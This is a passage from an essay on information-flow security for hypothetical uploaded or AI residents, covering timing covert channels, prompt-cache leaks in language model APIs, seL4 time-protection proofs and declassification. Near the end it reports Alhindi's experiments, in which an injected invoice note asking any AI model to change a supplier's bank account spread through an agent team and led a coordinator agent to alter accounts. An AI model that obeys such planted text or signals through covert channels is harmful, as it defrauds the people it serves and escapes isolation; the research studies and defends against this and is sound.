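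The totals in the table are worst cases, however, because capacity assumes that the sender is trying to communicate and that both sides use the best possible code. If Ada is just going about her life, Ben gets whatever her activity happens to reveal, and much of it may be useless to him. Millen also lists practical obstacles to a deliberate leak. Someone has to plant a malicious program near the secret, and it has to run at the same time as its partner, over a long period, without setting off an alarm. These obstacles would matter less to a very capable neighbour who had centuries to work.

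### Short messages

Even a slow channel can leak a short secret. Millen mentions a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second. Anyone with the key could read everything it protects.

Moskowitz and Kang go further and show that even zero capacity does not make a system safe. In their example, a channel carries one bit at a time without errors, but each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. Capacity is a long-run rate, so here it is exactly zero, yet 4 bits get through in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, Ben could learn in 15 seconds which of 16 candidates Ada had voted for. He could not get her diary this way in any reasonable time, since 20 bits would take 12 days and 30 bits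 34 years.

They therefore proposed a small message criterion for use alongside capacity. It specifies how much a system may leak by setting a message's length in bits, the time it takes and the percentage of it that arrives correctly. Designers can set stricter values for more sensitive information. Residents would probably want very strict ones, because one bit can reveal some of the most dangerous facts about a person, such as whether Ada is planning to leave.

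Moskowitz and Kang had also designed a device called the "pump" with short messages in mind. It passes messages from a less secret program to a more secret one and sends back confirmations after partly random delays. They report that the delays make it very difficult to send even a tiny message back quickly, and that the pump reduces speed only slightly when the two programs work at about the same pace.

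### Leaks between customers of shared machines

Companies already use the same hardware to run programs for customers who don't trust each other. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud!* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009), an early study of cloud computing, investigated Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines. It showed that a customer could get a virtual machine placed on the same physical computer as a chosen target and then extract information from the target.

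Recent studies of AI services are closer to the residents' situation, particularly for residents that are AI models. With prompt caching, a server keeps the intermediate calculations from a customer's text and reuses them when a later request begins the same way, so it answers sooner. If all customers share the cache, a quick answer may reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. Using random text and their own accounts, the researchers compared response times for requests that a cache could have sped up with those for entirely new requests. They found caching at 8 providers, and at 7 of these, including OpenAI, at least one model's cache was shared among all customers. The timings also revealed an unpublished part of the internal design of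 an OpenAI model. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, and commercial services now generally limit each cache to one account or organisation.

Other researchers have tried to keep the shared cache and hide its effects. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that many of these defences fail because they disguise only the response to the request that used the cache, while the time saved also noticeably affects other customers' requests. In a replay of real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity, a single attempt was nearly always enough to tell whether someone had sent a given text of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) or more. Random delays helped only when they averaged at least about ten times the time saved. The attacker has to guess the text in advance and learns only whether the guess was right, so the leak would look tiny if measured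 in bits per second, but one correct guess could be enough to expose a resident with a dangerous opinion.

Sun and Xiao also proved a limit on what any such defence can achieve. Under non-interference, a text Ada has sent can't make Ben's answer faster, since he would see the difference, so only the provider can keep the savings. If the provider tolerates a small leakage ε, the benefit a customer can get from the texts of k other accounts is at most roughly proportional to k times ε.

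Customers can sometimes detect savings even when the provider keeps them. Sun and Xiao found that a graphics processor runs faster after sitting idle, so skipping work for one customer can speed up the next job. Models leave out this kind of physical effect, but customers can detect it by timing their own requests. On a single server, the provider can in principle hide the savings perfectly, but it has to add delays whenever a request might have used the cache, even when none did.

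A verified kernel would not have prevented the leaks through shared caches. A server that answers both Ada and Ben has to receive messages from each and reply to each, so the policy already allows information to pass from Ada to Ben through it. Ben could find out what Ada had sent, and the seL4 theorem would still hold.

The dependable remedy is to stop sharing the cache. According to *Mirage* (2026), giving each user a separate cache eliminates timing leaks between users but prevents them from reusing work they have in common. *Mirage* proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising response times once someone appears to be probing it. Sun and Xiao found that defences that react to suspicious behaviour give no guarantee against this kind of guessing, and they recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another. Residents who trust nobody would each need their own cache,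 and the custodian would have to repeat for Ben any work it had already done for Ada.

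## Can leaks through timing be proved absent?

Giving each resident a separate cache of recent requests closes one timing channel in one kind of server. But the processor also has caches, and residents who take turns on it share them whatever software they run. In 2013, Murray and colleagues left such channels out of the seL4 theorem and doubted that anyone could close them all on commercial hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that seL4's developers at first thought it infeasible to prove that no such channel exists. Some of them are now working on that proof, for processors with features that commercial ones lack.

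### How one resident slows another

A processor can read data from a cache much faster than from main memory. The cache is small, so when Ada's work loads new data into it, some of Ben's is removed. On Ben's next turn, some of his data takes longer to load, and from these delays he can work out roughly which addresses Ada used. This can happen even though both have accessed only their own memory and the kernel has worked correctly.

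Other components keep traces of recent work to speed up what comes next. Branch predictors predict which way a program will go at its next decision, and prefetchers predict which data it will need. Another small store holds recent address translations. All of these affect how fast a program runs but never its results. The processor's official description, the instruction set architecture, therefore leaves them out, and so does the seL4 model.

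Timing leaks can be large. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports a leak of 1.6 bits per round through the data cache alone on an unprotected RISC-V processor. With turns of a millisecond, a malicious program in Ada's partition could pass a 256-bit encryption key to Ben in less than a third of a second. The experiments used deliberate signalling because a defence that stops it also stops accidental leaks by the same route.

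### Divide, reset and wait

Ge and colleagues proposed time protection, a set of operating-system mechanisms that stop one partition from affecting another's timing, and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Time protection requires the kernel to either divide each shared component among the partitions or reset it whenever the kernel switches partitions.

The kernel can divide the large caches outside the processor's cores. The physical address of a piece of data determines which section of such a cache can hold it. Engineers say two pages of memory have the same colour if they compete for the same section. If the kernel gives Ada only red pages and Ben only blue ones, neither can push the other's data out of these caches.

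The kernel can separate only as many residents in this way as there are colours. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) gives the number as 64 or more for the largest cache of a modern processor. That is too few for thousands of minds, so the kernel would have to empty part of the cache when switching between residents who shared a colour.

Each partition also needs its own copy of the kernel. Different requests load different parts of the kernel into the cache, so a program can signal by choosing which requests to make. When Ge and colleagues coloured the partitions' memory but had them share a kernel, this channel carried 395 bits per second, nearly four times the rate that the Orange Book calls high. Giving each partition its own copy cut the leak to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per round of 2 milliseconds. They count anything below 1 millibit as closed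 or negligible, but 0.6 millibits per round is 0.3 bits per second, or more than a megabyte a year.

Colouring doesn't work for the small caches and predictors inside each core, partly because programs reach them through virtual addresses, which the kernel does not control. The kernel has to clear them at every switch instead. Clearing creates a new leak, because the processor must first save whatever data Ada changed, which takes longer the more she changed. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before letting Ben start.

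Ada could also signal Ben by having one of her devices interrupt his turn. The 2013 proof required all interrupts except the timer's to be turned off. Ge and colleagues instead assign each interrupt to a partition and block it during other partitions' turns.

A switch from Ada to Ben then has five main steps:

1. The timer ends Ada's turn, and the kernel blocks her devices' interrupts.
2. The processor changes to Ben's copy of the kernel, which unblocks his interrupts.
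3. The kernel clears the caches and predictors inside the core.
4. It loads the few kernel records that all partitions still share, always in the same order.
5. It waits until the fixed time and then starts Ben's turn.

### What Ge and colleagues measured

To test these mechanisms, Ge and colleagues had one program send random signals by varying its use of a component while another program timed its own work. They then estimated how much information each signal carried. Noise makes this estimate come out above zero even when nothing leaks, so they also shuffled the results at random to see how large an estimate chance alone could produce, and counted anything larger as a leak. The table gives some of their results in millibits per signal.

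| What carries the signal | Processor | Unprotected | With time protection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache inside the core | x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Branch history | x86 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-level cache | x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Data cache inside the core | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Length of the receiver's turn | Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

They also repeated a known attack in which a program on one core recovers a secret key by observing how another core uses the cache while decrypting a file. After they divided the cache, the program could no longer detect any of the other core's activity.

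The clear failure was the second-level cache on x86. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, because switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the threshold of 4.1. If Ben received one 50-millibit signal every 20 milliseconds, he would get 2.5 bits per second, or about 10 megabytes a year.

The protection had little effect on speed. When the test programs shared a core with an attacking program, they ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster with the protection than without it. Some ran faster because the attacking program could no longer push their data out of the cache. Emptying every cache at each switch would have taken 271 microseconds on x86 instead of 30.

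Ge and colleagues acknowledge that measurements can never prove that no leak exists. A cleverer receiver might find a signal that their test programs missed on the same hardware.

### A new contract with the hardware

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison 2026) lists what the processors in these tests lacked. The x86 processor had no instruction for clearing only the small caches, so Ge's kernel had to fill them with its own data to push everything else out. This method depends on replacement rules that the manufacturer doesn't publish. On both x86 and Arm, the kernel could neither clear nor switch off some of the hidden components. No processor had a hardware mechanism for waiting until an exact time.

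The project page *Time Protection aka Timing Channel Prevention* concludes that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware, which agrees with the doubts raised in 2013. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that publishes the page and leads this work, proposes changing the hardware.

The instruction set architecture works as a contract between the people who make processors and the people who program them. It specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, which leaves manufacturers free to make processors faster. The group wants the contract to include some facts about time as well:

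- The operating system can either divide or reset every hidden component that affects timing.
- Each reset finishes within a known maximum time, and the operating system can wait until a fixed moment.
- The time that an operation takes depends only on specified parts of the hidden state. For example, reading an address through an outer cache may take longer only because of data that competes for the same place in it.

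Manufacturers could keep these promises without revealing how their predictors work.

Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction, fence.t, to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core, to prevent leaks through timing. Their first version cleared the caches, the branch predictors and the store of address translations, but some information still leaked. One reason was that the cache used a small random-number generator to choose which entry to replace, and the generator's state depended on what had run before.

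Their second version cleared a longer list of components, but a leak sometimes came back because the reset signal reached different components at slightly different moments. Information could move from a component that had not yet been cleared into one that had. The final version clears everything in the core except what programs are allowed to keep, such as register contents. It closed every channel they tested, without anyone having to identify each leaky component in advance.

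Resetting without waiting made one channel much worse. Out of a possible 8 bits per round, the length of the switch leaked 1.3 on the original processor and 7.3 with a reset that didn't wait. When fence.t also waited for a fixed time, the estimate fell to 1.4 millibits, below the threshold of 1.6 millibits.

At a billion cycles and a thousand switches per second, fence.t takes about 2.1% of the processor's time, mostly to save changed data from the cache. With a cache that passes every change on immediately, it takes 0.3%. The extra circuits add 0.13% to the core's area.

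CVA6 is a fairly simple processor that starts instructions in order. Faster ones rearrange their instructions and have much more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapts the method to one of these, the OpenC910, with a 1.0% loss in performance. Wistoff (2024) reported at a conference on seL4 that a chip containing CVA6 with fence.t has been manufactured. A RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the official standard, but until manufacturers adopt it, residents would need machines built specially for them.

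### Proving the absence of leaks without a clock

A proof about timing would seem to require knowing how long everything takes. That is hopeless on a modern processor, where the same instruction can take hundreds of times longer in one hidden state than in another, and manufacturers don't publish the details. Heiser, Klein and Murray argued that the proof can do without them. Let d be the time that Ben's next step takes, and let h be the hidden hardware state that can affect this step. Then

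d = f(h)

where f is some fixed function that nobody needs to know. If h is the same whatever Ada did, d is the same too.

A proof that h does not depend on Ada must show that her accesses never reach Ben's share of the divided caches, that the kernel resets everything else at each switch, and that it waits until the right moment. These are facts about what the kernel does, so the methods used to prove seL4 correct can be applied to them. The approach in effect treats a timing channel as a storage channel through hidden state.

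This is difficult because h depends on the exact order in which programs and the kernel use memory, and the C code does not determine that order. Compilers and processors both rearrange memory accesses. In the earlier confidentiality proof, the team settled the visible choices in the kernel's description, but they can't do the same for memory order without an exact model of the processor.

Buckley and colleagues record only which addresses the kernel might touch and ignore the order. Their proof covers every possible sequence of accesses to the addresses in this set. During Ada's turn, the kernel has to satisfy

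touched addresses ⊆ Ada's memory

apart from the few records that all partitions share. The set may be larger than necessary. If the kernel reads one entry of a table, for example, the set can include the whole table, as long as all of it belongs to Ada. This also deals with the danger that refinement will introduce a leak. Whatever order the compiled program uses, the proof has already covered it if the program touches only addresses in the set.

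The argument also requires hardware in which the order of accesses during Ada's turn depends only on hidden state that she could observe herself. It would fail if the contents of Ben's share of the cache influenced that order.

### Two theorems from 2023

*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, by Sison, Buckley and colleagues, gives an exact definition of time protection that specifies which information may pass and when. The 2013 definition was inadequate because it lets everything Ada can observe flow to Ben if she may send him anything. Once the model includes hidden state, this would allow her to leak the contents of her caches to anyone she may message. Sison and colleagues proved, in about 7,900 lines of Isabelle, that a general model of an operating system satisfies the new definition. The model describes the kind of system that seL4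 is, but not seL4 itself.

Buckley and colleagues' theorem is closer to the real kernel, but it depends on three conditions. seL4's description must have a slightly stronger form of the confidentiality already proved, the kernel's operations must touch only the running partition's addresses, and the kernel must carry out each switch correctly. If these conditions hold and the hardware keeps the contract, no partition's secrets leak to another through the hidden state. Isabelle has checked this implication. As of 2023, nobody had proved that seL4 meets the conditions, and for the C code Buckley and colleagues stated only the result they expected to prove.

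Buckley and colleagues also found a flaw that the earlier measurements had missed. Ge's kernel tries to leave the cache in a known state before Ben's turn by loading the shared records (step 4 of the switch described above), but ordinary reads can guarantee this only if the cache's replacement rule is known. They now believe the step is unnecessary, because the kernel can divide almost all of these records among the partitions, leaving only the public timetable, which it always reads in the same way.

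### The seL4 proof in September 2026

The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out, and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur. Sison's September 2026 conference talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, divided the remaining work into five steps. The general definition from 2023 was complete, but the proof for seL4 itself was unfinished at every level.

| Step | State in September 2026 |
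|---|---|
| A. Prove time protection for seL4's description | In progress |
| B. Extend the refinement proof to the touched addresses | In progress, building on a student's thesis |
| C. Prove time protection for the C code | Not finished; needs A and B |
| D. Build one-way communication without timing leaks | A slow version works; a faster one is in development |
| E. Prove that this communication is safe | Still to come |

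Steps A to C cover only partitions that may not communicate at all.

The first plan for step A failed because it broke too many existing proofs. The team had made the kernel's description record each address the kernel touched, so even reading from memory changed the recorded state. Many seL4 proofs rely on read-only code leaving everything unchanged. The record changed in more than 125 places. After some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs about the description, with an unknown number at the levels below.

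The new plan fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The team now has to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside this set. The model of the C code includes a check on each access, and the invariant should guarantee that every check succeeds. Because the set stays fixed while the kernel runs, reading no longer changes the state, so the old proofs can be kept.

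The remaining work may go faster than it has in the past, because AI agents quickly repaired the xv6 proof after each change to that kernel. The seL4 Foundation still lists timing channels as outside the official proof.

### One-way messages

Suppose the policy lets Ada send information to Ben but forbids him to send anything back. The obvious method is to share a page of memory that she can write and he can only read. But Ben's reads also change the cache, so when Ada next uses the page, some of it may load slowly, and she can infer that he has been reading it.

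Even a simple notification from Ada to Ben can leak information about Ben back to Ada. To deliver it, the kernel has to write to Ben's part of memory, and how long this takes depends on the state of his cache. Buckley and colleagues point out that making every delivery take the same time would not be enough. Which addresses the kernel touches depends on whether Ben is ready to receive the notification, and those accesses leave traces in the caches inside the core, where Ada can detect them.

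Varun Sethu, a student in the group, built and compared several remedies for shared memory, which Sison summarises:

- The kernel can keep separate pages for Ada and Ben, and copy the data across when it switches between them. In the tests this removed the leak, but it added about 19–34% of overhead per page.
- It can reserve some cache colours for shared pages. This wastes space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. The kernel also has to clear the reserved part at each switch.
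- It can try to clear that part by loading other data into it. This still leaked when the shared area was large, and nobody could verify it without knowing how the cache chooses what to replace.

The team has since moved to a RISC-V system called Cheshire, whose cache the kernel can divide into shares of different sizes and clear one at a time. In September they were still adding the waiting time needed when a share is cleared. If this works, Ada could leave Ben long messages without the overhead of copying and without finding out whether he had read them.

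### Several cores, graphics processors and faulty hardware

The proof assumes a single core that runs one program at a time. Many processors support hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on the same core at once and share almost everything inside it. Heiser, Klein and Murray call this "fundamentally insecure" and conclude that two partitions must never run on the same core at the same time.

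Separate cores are safer, because the kernel can divide the caches between them, but they still share the connections to main memory. If Ada's core uses those connections heavily, Ben's slows down. In 2019 no mainstream processor could divide the connections' capacity strictly enough to stop two conspirators from signalling this way. Accidental leaks are probably less dangerous, since Ben could learn from the traffic that Ada is busy but not which addresses she is using. Wistoff reported in 2024 that main memory and the connections to it were still under investigation.

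When the aim is to stop conspirators, Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by giving all the cores to one partition at a time. On a machine with a thousand residents and turns of 10 milliseconds, each resident would run for 10 milliseconds in every 10 seconds. The custodian could put fewer residents on each machine, but it would need many more machines.

Residents that resemble today's AI models would do most of their thinking on graphics processors or similar chips, and none of these proofs covers what happens inside such a chip. The model of Sison and colleagues treats the chip as a device, and assumes that each device belongs to one partition and does not communicate with other devices. A graphics processor reserved for Ada might meet this assumption, but one she shared with Ben would not. Dividing the main processor's caches does not divide the caches inside the graphics processor, and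 fence.t resets only the core that runs it. The contract would also have to cover physical effects such as the speed-up after idling that Sun and Xiao found.

All of this depends on hardware that satisfies the contract, and even a processor designed for the purpose can violate it. Wistoff reports that an automatic tool found three violations of non-interference in the design of CVA6, and the designers then fixed them. Cyberagentur's *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten* lists a full verification of fence.t among the aims of the project the agency is funding.

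The waiting time is another weak point. Wistoff and colleagues measured the slowest switch they could produce at 21,755 cycles and set the wait to 22,000. If a rare combination of events took 23,000, Ben's turn would start late and he could learn something about Ada from the delay. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, the Sydney group and the company PlanV are working out the processor's delays directly from its design, to replace such measurements with a reliable upper limit.

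## What is left of the guarantee when residents talk, share and move?

The unfinished timing proof for seL4 covers only partitions that are not allowed to communicate. Total isolation is the easiest policy to state and prove, but the hardest to live with, because uploaded people would want to see their friends and artificial agents would want to work together. Every channel a policy permits weakens the guarantee, sometimes by more than it seems to.

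seL4's confidentiality theorem keeps Ada's memories from Ben only if she is not among his sources, the partitions whose information the policy allows to reach him directly or through go-betweens. Where nobody may talk, Ben has no source but himself. Now suppose that each of 1,000 residents may exchange messages with a few friends. Friends of friends also count as sources, so before long almost every resident is likely to be a source for almost every other. The theorem then no longer rules out that Ben learns Ada's secrets. The step-by-step argument behind it still limits the route, because information can move only along permitted channels. A secret of Ada's can reach Ben only if she and a chain of friends pass it on, knowingly or not. Whether they do is up to them, and no proof about the kernel covers it.

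### Secure systems that leak when connected

The theorem covers all the partitions of one machine together. Thousands of minds would probably need many machines with separate proofs, and residents would want to talk to residents on other machines. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether secure systems stay secure when connected. Under several standard definitions of security, they may not stay secure.

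*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example for nondeducibility. This is Sutherland's test, which requires that Ben can never rule out anything Ada might have done. Adapted to residents, the example has two post rooms, North and South, that handle private messages. Each room also sends private dummy messages at random moments. At some point North announces that counting has stopped, and each room then publishes whether the number of private messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Ben may read these results, but he must not learn whether any resident has used the post.

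Each room is secure on its own. If North publishes "odd", Ada could still have sent any number of messages, because North could have sent one more or one fewer dummy. Now suppose someone connects the rooms, so that each room's dummies go to the other and arrive immediately.

1. North sends 3 dummies and South sends 2. Each room has sent or received all 5, so both publish "odd".
2. If Ada also sends one message through North, North's total is 6 and it publishes "even". South still publishes "odd".

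The dummies no longer hide anything, because both rooms count the same ones. Whenever the two results differ, Ben knows that at least one resident has used the post. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

The weakness was already in South. A private message that arrives just before North's announcement changes what South publishes and leaves no time to hide the change with another dummy. McCullough's replacement definition, restrictiveness, forbids this. A restrictive system must accept any input at any time, since a refusal would itself be a signal, and private inputs must never change the part of its state that affects later public behaviour. South fails this test because it does not control when counting stops. North passes because it makes the announcement itself and can always send another dummy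 first, so a private message never changes which results it could publish. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and non-interference are the same property. The problem arises in systems that leave some behavior undetermined, such as when to send a dummy. Networks nearly always do, if only because message delivery times can vary.

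McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, examined which definitions still hold under which kinds of connection. In a cascade, one system passes its output to the next and gets nothing back. With feedback, each system responds to the other. The table includes noninference, which requires that deleting every private event from a possible run leaves another possible run.

| Definition that both systems satisfy | Holds for a cascade | Holds with feedback |
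|---|---|---|
| Restrictiveness | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes |
| Noninference | yes | yes |
| Generalized non-interference | yes | not always |

McLean recommends avoiding feedback whenever possible. Residents could follow this advice when they publish books but not when they converse, since what Ada says next depends on what Ben has just said. Conversation would need a definition from the first three rows, and two of those have serious drawbacks. Separability rules out almost all contact, and noninference lets private inputs influence what the public sees, as long as the public view would also have been possible without them.

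Later work widened the choice. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) gave a method of connecting systems that preserves non-interference even with feedback. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, proved many of the known results from a single lemma and found a definition that composes although it is weaker than was thought possible in an earlier paper. But Jif, SPARK Examiner and several other tools enforce a different condition, which ignores leaks through whether a program keeps making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side. A custodian that could show a valid certificate for every machine might therefore still run a network that leaks information.

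### Sharing one memory

Suppose Ada wants to show Ben her memory of a holiday and keep everything else private. Computer scientists call this deliberate, limited release declassification. The plain definitions cannot express it, because they allow either no flow from Ada to Ben or any flow at all. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many attempts to define something in between by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

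The question of what has the neatest mathematics. Let m and n be two possible contents of Ada's mind, and write m ≈ n if they include the same holiday memory, whatever else differs. Let s(m) be everything Ben sees when the contents are m. The system releases no more than the holiday if, for all m and n,

if m ≈ n, then s(m) = s(n)

The strictness depends on the choice of ≈. Ben is allowed to learn nothing if ≈ holds between any two minds, and everything if it holds only between identical minds.

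This condition does not determine who chooses what is released. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop is allowed to record four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can request different ones each time and soon learn the whole number. A rule that let Ben see one of Ada's memories a day would have the same flaw if he could choose the memory. One remedy is robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learns no more than one who only watches it.

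Limits on where information is released can apply to the route it takes. For example, Ada's memories might be allowed to leave only through one trusted program, as in policies with a go-between. The limits can also apply to the exact instruction in a program that releases something. Suppose Ada's software shows Ben the holiday if she is well and a day at work if she is ill. She has agreed to share either memory, but the choice between them could tell him about her health. Sabelfeld and Sands report that published definitions treat programs like this differently. Such programs satisfy Mads Dam's definition, but they satisfy one by Heiko Mantel and Sands only if they also openly release the fact on which the choice depends.

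Finally, a policy can specify when information may be released. A seller may release a software key only after the buyer has paid, and Ada might release her diary only after she has left the machine. Other definitions of this type allow a secret to leak in principle, but only after more computation than an attacker could do.

A definition that answers only one of these questions can permit absurd things. Under a definition called delimited release, the programmer marks the expressions that a program may reveal. Suppose Ada lets Ben have a short fingerprint of her diary, which lets him check later that she has not rewritten it but does not let him work back to the text. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if no other diary has the same fingerprint, the definition also accepts a program that gives him the diary itself. The fingerprint then identifies exactly one diary, and the definition does not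 account for how hard it is to recover the text from it. Delimited release therefore fails one of the tests Sabelfeld and Sands propose for future definitions, which is that a permitted release must never hide another leak.

Even a perfect definition controls only the release itself. Once Ben has seen the holiday, he can describe it to anyone the policy lets him talk to. If Cleo was on the same holiday, Ada's memory of it may include things that Cleo wanted to keep private. The kernel cannot detect this, because it treats everything in Ada's partition as Ada's.

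### The price of fixed shares

Residents who never talk to each other still share a machine. If the custodian gives more memory or processor time to whoever needs it most, each resident can learn something about the others' needs from its own share. Fixed shares, like Ada and Ben's quotas of 5 blocks each, prevent this but waste whatever a resident isn't using.

Fixed shares can waste a lot of capacity. Suppose each of 1,000 residents needs one extra processor for a tenth of the time, and that their busy moments are independent. With fixed shares, the machine needs 1,000 extra processors, of which 900 are idle on average. If the residents shared a common pool, 150 would be enough at least 99.9999% of the time. Isolation therefore requires almost seven times as many extra processors.

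As long as the pool did not show how full it was, it would leak only when it ran short. This would hardly ever happen by accident, unless some news made everyone busy at once. But 70 residents acting together could keep the pool full most of the time, and could signal to anyone outside their group by letting requests succeed or fail. This would violate an availability requirement McLean mentions, that one group's behaviour must not delay another group's responses. A pool that can run out cannot meet this requirement, though fixed shares can.

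A custodian could also treat each change of shares as a declassification. Suppose it looks at everyone's demand once a year and gives Ben one of four possible shares. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a measure of leakage based roughly on how many cases an observer can tell apart. Ben can tell apart at most four, so he learns at most 2 bits a year about the others. This is far below the military limits on covert channels, but over 300 years it comes to 600 bits, enough to leak a 512-bit encryption key if someone could steer the allocation.

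Moving residents between machines to even out the load has the same effect, because a resident who notices the move can infer that the old machine was busy.

Services that several residents share also need processor time. In the accounts office that Alhindi built on seL4, each AI agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per period, and the shared tools have no budgets of their own. A tool runs only when an agent calls it, and it runs on that agent's time, so an agent that floods a tool with calls uses up only its own budget. This protects availability, but information can still pass between agents through what a tool stores.

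### Arrivals, departures and new friendships

The seL4 theorem assumes a fixed list of partitions and permissions, including channels that nobody can remove while the machine runs. But residents would be born, leave, make friends and fall out. If the custodian created channels for every possible friendship at the start (499,500 pairs for 1,000 residents), the policy would allow everyone to send information to everyone, and the theorem would protect nobody's secrets.

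seL4 itself is more flexible than the theorem. Alhindi notes that a running program can create capabilities for new components and withdraw them later. The drawback is that residents could no longer read the whole policy before the machine starts, and any analysis of who can affect whom would have to keep up with the changes.

Security is also harder to define when the policy changes. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a system by Michael Hicks and colleagues that aims for "noninterference between updates", meaning that ordinary non-interference holds from one policy change to the next. According to Sabelfeld and Sands, the only exact condition that Hicks and colleagues stated covers programs in which no update happens. A custodian could come close to noninterference between updates by restarting the machine with a new policy once a year. A separate theorem would then cover each year, but none would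 cover the restart.

Some of the difficulties are about what the residents want, and someone has to settle them before there is anything to prove:

- **Old secrets.** Ada tells Ben something while he has no other friends. A year later, the policy lets him write to Cleo. Ada may have spoken freely only because Ben had nobody to tell. Should her old message count as information that may now reach Cleo?
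- **Ended friendships.** Closing the channel between Ada and Ben stops new messages but leaves him with his memories of the old ones. To remove those, the custodian would have to alter his mind, which violates his integrity.
- **Changes as signals.** If Ada closes the channel because of something private, the closure tells Ben about it. In the same way, when a newcomer asks for a partition and the custodian refuses, the newcomer learns that the machine is full.
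- **Temporary access.** Developers who use kernels of seL4's family commonly install monitors for a while to find faults or keep logs. For a resident, this would be a change of policy that lets a stranger in.

When a resident leaves, the kernel must also erase that resident's memory before giving the space to somebody else. Otherwise, the newcomer would inherit whatever was left there.

### When the message is the danger

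Even if the custodian solves all these problems and each message travels only where it should, a message can still do harm. A kernel controls who may write to whom but doesn't check what they write, and Alhindi's experiments with AI agents show how much harm permitted messages can do.

In Alhindi's AgentDojo tests, limiting agents to the capabilities they needed cut the share of successful attacks from 48% to 7%. The agents also completed fewer of their real tasks, 58% instead of 68% without an attack and 43% instead of 46% under attack, but these differences could be due to chance. About half of the remaining successful attacks sent money to the attacker through a payment function that the task required.

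A second experiment tested whether harmful text could spread through a team. In Alhindi's accounts office, one agent reads suppliers' emails, another checks the invoices, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. A coordinator assigns the work and keeps the bank's list of suppliers' accounts. Every agent and every tool has its own partition. Two agents can exchange work only if they share a link, which consists of two regions of memory. Each agent writes to one region and reads from the other. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel attaches a number that identifies the caller, so a hijacked agent cannot pretend to be another.

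Alhindi sent the office a genuine-looking invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. Only the email agent could read the mailbox, and it had no access to the bank. In 23 of 40 runs, the email agent and the invoice agent passed the note on to the coordinator. In 7 of those runs the coordinator changed the account, and in one it also replaced the accounts of two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money because the office had already approved the invoices with the old accounts, but the next payments would have gone to the wrong accounts. The kernel blocked none of these steps because each used a permitted link.

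Alhindi's analysis had predicted this danger before the system ran. It extends a rule of thumb from the company Meta, under which no agent should have all three of the following: text from untrusted sources (U), private data (P), and the power to change or send something (C). Each agent in the office obeyed the rule. Alhindi's check applies it to the team by following the links. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through others, and let R(P) be the same for private data. The team breaks the rule if

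some agent in both R(U) and R(P) has a function of type C

Four of the five agents met this condition. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards the rest of the email. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

Alhindi tested only one small team against one email, using a single model on the same emulated, unverified prototype. The analysis also applies only to a team whose members and links never change.

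A machine full of residents would fail the same check almost automatically. Residents have private memories, can act, and read what others write to them, so any resident who may talk to a stranger has all three properties without a go-between. The repair that worked for invoices would be unbearable for friends, because it would reduce every letter to a few approved fields. When a team needs the full text, Alhindi suggests removing some of the links along which it could spread, or giving the exposed agents fewer powers or less private data. Residents would then have to choose between having less power and returning to isolation.

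Other researchers have built defences that check what an agent does with a message. Alhindi describes one called CaMeL, in which a trusted model plans the work from the user's request alone and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. A policy can then block a payment if the recipient's name came from an email. This works for payments because someone can say in advance which uses of an email are wrong, but it is much harder to say which letters should be allowed to change Ada's mind.

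### Can mathematics define a mind's boundary?

Kernels protect partitions, and a partition is only a share of a machine. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define the boundary of a living thing itself, whether a cell, a person or all of humanity. Critch hopes that AI systems could learn to respect such boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the whole world at each moment into four parts. For Ada they would be roughly these:

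- V, the "viscera", is her interior, including her memories and thoughts.
- A, the active boundary, is what she mainly controls and uses to affect the world, such as the messages she sends.
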